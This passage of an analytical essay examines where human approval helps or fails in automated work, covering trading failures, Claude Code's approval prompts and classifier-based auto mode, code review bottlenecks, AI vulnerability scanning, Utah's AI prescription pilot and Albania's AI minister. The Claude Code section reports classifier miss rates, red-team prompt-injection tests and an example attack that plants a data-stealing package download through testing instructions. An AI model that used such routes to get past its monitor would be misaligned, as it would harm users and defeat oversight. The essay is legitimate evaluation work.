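2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked.
3. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August customers' orders reached that server, switched on Power Peg, and caused it to send further orders without stopping.

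While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks, buying and selling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

People had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the disabled function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and could not stop the orders. While the system was still trading, the technology team then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This switched on the old function there too and made the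 losses worse.

The technician's slip was no worse than the pharmacy clerk's typing 40 for 400. A person who takes ten seconds to enter each order by hand can enter 270 in 45 minutes, and someone may notice a mistake in that time. Knight's system was making nearly 1,500 trades a second. Automation had moved the human error from entering one order to installing a program, where one mistake affected every order that followed.

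The simplest remedy still involved a person. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation could have prevented the event. It also found that Knight had controls on orders before they reached the faulty system but too few on the orders that came out. A program that compared the two would have detected 212 orders going in and millions coming out, and once the trading had started it would have been much more useful than a second technician.

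### Limits, halts and delays

By 2012 Peterffy, who had done much to speed up trading, thought it should slow down, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. Regulators and exchanges had already begun to restrict it. The main American restriction is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The SEC's proposal for the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), lists both computer malfunction and human error as sources of mistaken orders.

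Under the rule, a broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it appears to be a mistake or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. With few exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", as the SEC put it when it adopted the rule. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year, but the rule doesn't require a person to approve or execute an ordinary order.

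Knight was already subject to the rule when its system failed. Its compliance staff had reviewed the existing controls and mostly confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost from the mistake, so a firm undeterred by the risk of such a loss had little more to fear from the fine. The rule may still have prevented other disasters, but those would not appear in enforcement records.

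A *circuit breaker* stops trading when a price has moved too far. Citigroup had its own in CitiSmart, which suspended an order if the share's price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. The bank raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. At 15%, the breaker suspended only eight of the mistaken orders in May 2022. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more, and Citigroup went back to 5% four days after the error.

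Some halts return work to people. A suspended order in CitiSmart stayed suspended until staff released it, in effect an approval step for unusual cases. The NYSE went further in its Hybrid Market, where a sharp price movement could temporarily switch a share from automatic trading to a slower auction run by people. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) examines the exchange's automation between 2003 and 2012. Its title refers to a design that keeps a market's human relationships intact. The paper's analysis of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, suggests that this design made the exchange more resilient. This was a qualitative study of one exchange, so it supports the idea but doesn't measure the benefit.

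Returning work to people helps only if they can do it in time. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two by hand and resubmitted it, but only the first two million shares got in before the closing auction ended. They didn't notice the rejected sale until afterwards. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

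In response, Citigroup changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limit. This automated a routine calculation that staff had been doing by hand in a hurry. The bank also added a human check where an order was risky and there was time to think, by requiring a senior manager to approve any order without a price limit before a trader placed it.

*Speed bumps* are deliberate delays, usually far shorter than a second, that an exchange applies to incoming orders. They protect dealers from very fast traders much as the specialist's ten seconds did, but they are too short for a person to act in. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), a bibliography of research, summarises a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which spreads narrowed, dealers offered to trade more shares, and traders cancelled fewer orders after one market introduced a speed bump. So a market can recover some of the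 benefits of human slowness without using people, at least where the benefits came from the delay itself.

People can still be useful in a crisis. Research on the Swiss franc found that algorithms added to volatility while human traders reduced it. Market-wide halts give people time to decide whether to trade, although machines usually execute their decisions.

### AI agents as customers

Brokers have begun to let customers connect AI agents that can place orders. An agent may read the news, choose a share and buy it, leaving its owner to approve the trade or do nothing. Like Peterffy's computer, it both plans and executes trades, but a language model can also respond to instructions and documents that no trading rule covers.

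The market access rule already covers an agent's orders if they reach an exchange through an American broker. The SEC wrote it to apply broadly to the trading access brokers provide, including to customers who direct their own trading. A broker therefore cannot leave the limits to the company that built the agent.

This may be harder to enforce. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American broker regulator FINRA, lists recurring failures such as unreasonable capital and credit limits. Some firms relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how the controls worked, and some let an exchange set their limits. Those failures concern ordinary trading software. An agent built by one company and connected to a broker by another would give a careless broker more opportunities to repeat them.

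Limits of this kind would stop an agent that tried to sell $444 billion of shares or sent the same order a million times, but not one that misread a news story and put a customer's savings into the wrong company, because that order would be of an ordinary size and at an ordinary price. Catching that mistake requires a person or system to check the order against what the customer wanted. Each order would be small by Citigroup's standards, but if thousands of customers use the same agent, it could make the same mistake for all of them at the same time.

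### Why trading may be a poor guide

Trading suits machines unusually well. Shares are digital, so a computer can transfer ownership by changing a record. Orders are also standard, so a program needs to specify little more than the name of the share, the number to buy or sell and the price, all of which every broker understands in the same way. The pharmacy chain's transfer is almost as simple to enter, but someone still has to find the boxes, load them onto a lorry and put them on shelves.

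Feedback is also fast. Citigroup's trader saw the bank's exposure moving the wrong way within 11 minutes of placing the order, and Knight's staff saw unwanted positions as soon as the market opened, though they did not fix the problem quickly. Fast feedback lets firms learn from millions of trades a year, and few other kinds of plan produce so many results so quickly.

Traders can also use implementation shortfall to measure what execution costs them, including the cost of delay. An investor can then compare a broker with an algorithm and choose the cheaper one. This makes the competitive pressure described earlier far stronger than it would be in a business where nobody knows what slow execution costs.

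Even under these conditions, the NYSE took 30 years to move from automatic routing to the Hybrid Market, partly because its early reforms protected the specialists. Industries that handle physical goods and do less standardized work might take longer, although today's machines are much more capable than those of 1976. They will also find it harder to know whether the change was worthwhile. Citigroup could calculate the cost of its mistaken basket to the nearest million dollars, but a hospital that follows an AI system's treatment plan a week late may never find out how the delay affected the patient.

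## What AI agent deployments show

In software, too, machines already do much of the execution. Code is digital, so an AI system can change it directly, and programmers often find out quickly when something breaks. But the field has no agreed measure of output and nothing as exact as implementation shortfall, so the evidence on what people add or lose is rougher than in trading.

Users of early chat assistants had to carry out the suggestions themselves. A programmer described a fault, copied the suggested code into her files, ran it and pasted any error message back into the chat. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which looks for traces of AI-written code on the hosting site GitHub, dates the emergence of *coding agents* to the first half of 2025. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit the files and run the commands themselves. From a short description of a task, they can produce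 a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared program.

Claude Code originally asked the programmer for permission before every command and file change. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) notes that this limited unattended work and could interrupt longer tasks. Most of the evidence from agent deployments concerns this approval step, so it shows how well people give permission for work that a machine then does, but little about how well they would do the work by hand.

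### A thousand planted commands

Users were approving 93% of these requests by March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company blamed "approval fatigue", the same loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and offered *auto mode* as an alternative, in which an AI classifier examines each action before it runs. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This is checked execution, except that the checker assesses each case instead of applying a fixed rule. It can stop a dangerous command that nobody thought to list, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

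Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed that the change took effect on 14 August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons, mainly an experiment on 1,053 paid testers.

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

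The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring permission from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, which means they were not supplying knowledge that it lacked, a case of high overlap in Amin and colleagues' model.

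### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the agent and also judged the people who supervise it, a conflict of interest similar to the East India Company's. The testers had no project of their own in the study, so an approval could not harm them. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the 13.6% could be too high or too low, though only a very large error would change the ranking.

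The comparison counts only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on it, so an operator also needs to know how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Anthropic gives limited evidence from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block. This figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks.

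Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but more weakly. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the system had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have had slightly more of this harm per session overall.

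Outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, the use of hidden instructions in a web page or document to hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost none left for the classifier to stop.

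The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that Anthropic's auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He describes an attack in which a program's testing instructions tell the agent to download a harmless-looking package that steals data. He doubts that any classifier could catch this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

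An 11% miss rate is still about an eighth of the testers', so auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than manual approval only if it led people to run about eight times as many. As with trading agents, the larger worry is one mistake shared by many users. If the same dangerous command reached 1,000 people who review as badly as the testers did, about 136 would refuse it, and some of them might raise the alarm. But a command that the classifier wrongly approves could get through for every user, so even a small error rate can lead to a rare but very large loss.

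Anthropic also reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This does not show that auto mode caused the increase, because people who choose such a tool may already be more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that, at one software company, developers who adopted AI tools early were already producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations.

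On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscribers. It said that it had used its findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but that the data were specifically about Claude Code. The experiment therefore gives weaker support for the October change than for the August one, since an agent that works on someone's letters or accounts can make mistakes that look nothing like a dangerous command.

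Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, even though people missed six out of seven dangerous commands in a test. The recommendation makes sense if people review a few important actions much more reliably than hundreds of trivial ones. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

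### Users who had already switched off the checks

Many users had bypassed the approval step before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing permissions for certain commands, many of them so broad that they allowed practically anything. For example, a rule that permits every Python command also permits a Python program that deletes every file. The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

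For these users, the new default could add a check. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions, so the classifier would check commands that had been running unattended under them. Anyone who had been reading every request would lose a safeguard, but judging by the approval rates, few people were doing that.

People also loosen their control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while those with 750 sessions of experience ran more than 40% that way. But Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

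The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stopping it when something looked wrong, and had not simply stopped paying attention. It is weaker evidence that they supervised more closely, because a user who approves every action can refuse the next request instead of interrupting. Interrupting also works only when the user can see the problem before the damage is done, so it is little help with a command that deletes a folder in a second.

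Trust in the agent may explain only part of the trend. Manual approval was the default, so some people may have been adjusting the product to a preference they already had. The copy of the study in The Greek Courier (2026) includes this caveat. People who dislike working with agents are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Delay was enough to make individuals bypass the checks. Users switched off the checks because the requests interrupted them, without measuring how many dangerous commands they had been catching. The evidence of error from the 1,053 testers came later, when the question was whether everyone else should follow, and it helped to justify bypassing the checks by default.

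### Where the queue moved

Removing one human step tends to make the next one the slowest. He and colleagues observed this at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

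Active developers at one company wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They treat this as an upper bound for other firms because the company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

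Someone still had to review the code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company's percentages convert into the following approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests that it had handled before:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
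| Approved it without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total (rounded) | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on more pull requests than before, even though the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention to give, and most of the extra work did not receive it. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically grew from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to let AI tools approve some of them.

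He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain each year. Review also remained slow, with AI-written pull requests taking about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The company had bypassed part of its human review because of a backlog, and He and colleagues observe that researchers have only begun to evaluate the automated reviewers that took over that part.

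*How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a vice-president of the software company Gearset, argues that agents make too many decisions for humans to check each one. His company makes an agent, so he has a stake in this view, but the company in He and colleagues' study did run into this limit.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who had not adopted one. *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in the table write and edit code alongside her. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a finished version of a program.

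| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When Demirer and colleagues add the effect of agents that work on their own until a task is finished, the combined gain from all the tools is 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. They explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Their best estimate of σ, the ease of substitution, is 0.25. If human effort stays the same and the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor of U, a standard function with their estimates makes the output of that stage grow by a factor of

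(0.75U⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts a 54% increase in files, close to the 51% in the data. Applying it four more times, once for each later stage, gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with 10% in the data. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents raise releases by more because they also help with the later stages.

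Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these figures, so the close fit is not an independent test of the model, which they call highly stylised. People at the later stages may also have been holding back little of value. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. If much of the extra software would find no users, delaying its release does almost no harm, and an operator that blames the reviewers for the delay is overstating V*.

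### Work that still needs steering

Agents also depend on people for guidance, as well as permission. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's own researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need "significant human steering", particularly on complex work.

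This is good evidence against the idea that operators could simply remove people from long tasks, because it comes from a company with strong reasons to automate those tasks and unusually good access to the best models. It is less exact than it sounds, because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed help. Some agents might have succeeded anyway, and in other cases the researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted.

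The figure is also an average over a period when success rates were generally rising, so it may already be too high for the newest agents. Meanwhile, the attention available for each agent is shrinking. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's work. If long tasks still need steering, the operator will have to choose which agents to leave alone, and judging by the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, it will probably leave most of them alone.

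### How much of the failure the requests caused

The testers did fail in one clear sense, because a classifier given the same commands did far better and its performance did not decline as the session went on. People get bored, and no plausible amount of extra care would let them match a classifier that examines every command.

The induced failure reading also has support, because people missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 or more requests. At face value, the build-up of requests within a session explains 12 of those 95 percentage points, or about an eighth of the late misses. Even that share is uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

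But the early figure does not show what a well-rested reviewer can do. Testers who had used such tools before may already have had a habit of clicking "approve". Testers also had to decide on a single command in the middle of other work, and a command can be hard to judge without its context. Citigroup's trader, who faced a list of 711 warnings, had a similar problem. The design of the approval step may therefore have caused many of the remaining misses too, though the experiment cannot show how many.

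The way people treat plans is the clearest sign that design matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Part of this difference is unrelated to attention. Most single commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a good plan because she has thought of something she prefers. Still, people who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them. They can see from a plan what the agent is trying to do, and they know better than any classifier whether they want it done.

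A fairer experiment would give people fewer requests, explain each one in plain language and include the same dangerous commands. Auto mode creates some of these conditions by accident. Suppose an agent tries to run 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks nine of the dangerous ones and ten harmless ones. If the agent referred every blocked command to the user, she would have 19 decisions to make, nearly half of them about dangerous commands. She might do much better with that list than with the original 1,000. Anthropic compared the classifier with people who had to read everything, the condition in which people were most likely to do worse than the classifier.

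That choice of comparison gives some support to the view that the failure of manual approval was a pretext. Anthropic wanted its agents to run for longer, and its announcement says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long-running work alone for hours. It aimed for auto mode to be at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is an easy standard to meet if the average user has stopped reading them. On the other hand, a quarter of sessions were already running without checks, so the company had little need to invent a failure. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier, kept manual approval as an option and told people to use it when the stakes are high.

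The evidence against human reviewers is strongest for single commands, where it justifies having a machine do the routine checks. It does not extend to plans, which users still reject often, or to finished code. The company that He and colleagues studied began to do without human reviewers for finished code before anyone had tested whether the machines caught as many defects.

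## Plans that wait for institutions and physical work

A software company owns its code and employs its reviewers, so it can hand their work to a machine whenever it likes. An operator has less freedom to do this when its plan depends on people it does not control, such as a doctor who must approve a prescription or a receptionist who must stay on the line.

### Flaws that machines find and people repair

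In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find security flaws in software on its own. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By May the model had flagged about 23,000 possible flaws.

After a software flaw is found, people still have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, tell the maintainers, and then write, test and release a *patch*, or repair, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*. Anthropic said that progress on software security was now limited by "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

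Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of about nine weeks of these reports. Anthropic reported 1,596 verified flaws to maintainers, or about 25 a day, and they visibly repaired about one and a half a day. The median acknowledgement took about five hours, so maintainers were not ignoring the reports, but only 6% of the flaws had a patch by the end of the period. At that pace, repairing the rest would have taken nearly three years, even if the model had found nothing more. The true share of repaired flaws was probably higher, because some maintainers release fixes without announcing them.

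The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 9 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

These figures make the maintainers look slower than they are. In the spring, Anthropic had sent maintainers only about 7% of what the model flagged, so many of the 37,966 findings may never have reached them. The repair count also seems to omit many fixes. The programmer pancake (2026) notes in *Myths in R2Land* that one Firefox release in April contained 271 fixes for flaws Mythos had found.

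Firefox had more than 100 developers working on its flaws for roughly two months. Pancake maintains radare2, a program of over a million lines, almost alone and as a hobby. He applied to use Anthropic's free scanner in October, and two weeks later 372 reports arrived at one in the morning. He found no false alarms among them. His project's rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours, but even at ten minutes each, 372 repairs would take 62 hours. The two programs differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the workload mostly caused the failure, and that adding maintainers would help more than replacing them.

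Maintainers also catch mistakes in vulnerability reports. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had earlier confirmed about 91% of the findings they checked, so either curl is unusual or its maintainers define vulnerabilities more strictly. A machine that repaired every reported flaw without asking them would have made many unnecessary changes to curl's code.

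Anthropic calls the maintainers a bottleneck and also sells a possible remedy. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), its corporate customers have access to Claude Security, a tool meant to make finding and patching flaws easier. Anthropic has also worked with an open-source foundation to help maintainers sort through reports, which supports the human implementers instead of bypassing them. It cannot install repairs in other people's projects on its own. A company that uses an open-source program can put a machine-written patch into its own copy, but must then maintain that copy itself.

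Writing patches automatically would remove only part of the delay. Serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average, whereas Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix inside a company. If a machine wrote every patch instantly, a four-month wait would shrink by about an eighth. Much of the remaining time goes on public warnings, updates to scanning software, and tests. Tests are needed because a patch can make a program reject data it used to accept, or force changes in other programs that rely on it.

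*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in mid-November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies, and cites press reports that hurried patches may be to blame. If so, the slow testers had been preventing losses that nobody credited to them. Bank of America instead brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found, as weak-link models predict.

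Tuskira proposes treating fewer flaws as urgent. A company would first check whether the faulty code is running, who can reach it, whether attackers are already exploiting it and whether another defence blocks them. VulnCheck's data give this some support, since of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, it could identify only two that anyone had exploited. Many repairs can probably wait, so counting each day of delay as an equal loss exaggerates the implementation gap. Waiting could quickly become riskier if attackers get models as capable as Mythos.

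### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the complaint was that patients run out of medicine while waiting for prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, brought the state a proposal to automate renewals. Utah has a law that lets officials suspend rules for AI companies. The resulting pilot's aims include reducing delays and lapses in treatment, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

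In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States occur because patients don't take their medicines. He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. His examples included patients who cannot afford the medicine, and a faster renewal will not help them much.

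A patient confirms her identity on a website. The AI system looks up her prescription, asks about side effects and changes in her health, and either recommends a renewal or passes her to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A doctor still has to approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review only the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. In July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the company expected to move to full automation soon. But Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) describes doctors still approving every renewal in October, so the AI needed a doctor's approval for most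 of the year, even though headlines called it autonomous.

The state has published percentages for the first five months, which convert into these approximate numbers for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second did not | 43 |
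| Recommended renewal | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that it needed one | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The figures also measure only agreement between the doctors and the AI. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may lean towards it, as people do when they approve a coding agent's commands. And if doctors are the standard, agreeing with them can't show that the AI is better than they are, so the figures don't support the claim by Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

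A more modest claim has better support. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state has also begun an outside evaluation, which could settle whether the doctors' employer influenced the results.

Utah officials argue instead that the human alternative is less careful than people imagine. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that doctors often work through renewal requests in a queue with little individual review, although precise national data are scarce. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The officials acknowledge that the comparison with pharmacists is incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient and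 may remember her. The state could also have reduced delays by giving pharmacists more authority to renew prescriptions.

Nobody has yet shown that the pilot gets medicine to patients sooner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. The state planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

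In April, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head said members had learned of it from the news. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejects the request on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of only the first phase, because in the second a doctor reviews the prescription soon after the system issues it, and in the third doctors check a random sample.

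The board's protest had some effect. The memorandum, written the following month, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and making screening stricter for blood thinners. It also covered Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, the patient would bear nearly all of a rare, very large loss, and the company would have too little reason to keep the doctor. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Becker's reported that Doctronic also had malpractice insurance for the system.

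In October Utah approved three more medical pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, for the next 400 afterwards, and then, once a month, at least 10% of prescriptions. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

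Besides reaching those numbers, Nolla must meet two other requirements to move to the next phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The reviewing doctors must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must never miss a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic would fall short of 95% if only its first reviewers' agreement counted (91%), but would reach it if either reviewer's agreement were enough (97%). The way the state counts agreement could therefore determine when a doctor stops approving prescriptions.

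### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government justified automation by citing distrust of officials. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the rank of minister and a role in state procurement to Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use the government's website. A recorded speech by its avatar promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

The complaint about officials has a real basis. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) notes that the European Commission has repeatedly raised corruption in procurement in its annual reports on Albania. But prosecutors have since accused managers at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of taking bribes to rig tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. AKSHI's director is among those charged. These are allegations, and nothing so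 far suggests that anyone used Diella itself to commit a crime.

Diella had not taken over from the officials either. A year later, journalists found that its role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development", with its technical specifications only just written. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that in November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system for procurement and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers an official presentation that month, which promised less bureaucracy as well as more transparency.

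An automatic system would take decisions away from the officials who judge bids, but it would give more influence to whoever writes the criteria and maintains the software. If those people are corrupt, one hidden change could affect every tender. A useful test would give officials and the system the same past tenders and have independent investigators judge both sets of decisions. Nobody can have run this test on the finished system, because its specifications have only just been written. Albania has good evidence that some officials failed, but none yet that the system would do better. The most reassuring part of the plan is Rama's promise that people will carry out manual checks.

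### When the machine is the failing implementer

Some companies have moved work in the other direction. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, shop and book travel. It can also phone American businesses to make appointments or ask for quotes, but some refused to talk to it. One Meta employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it learned the caller was an AI, according to the Financial Express article *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*.

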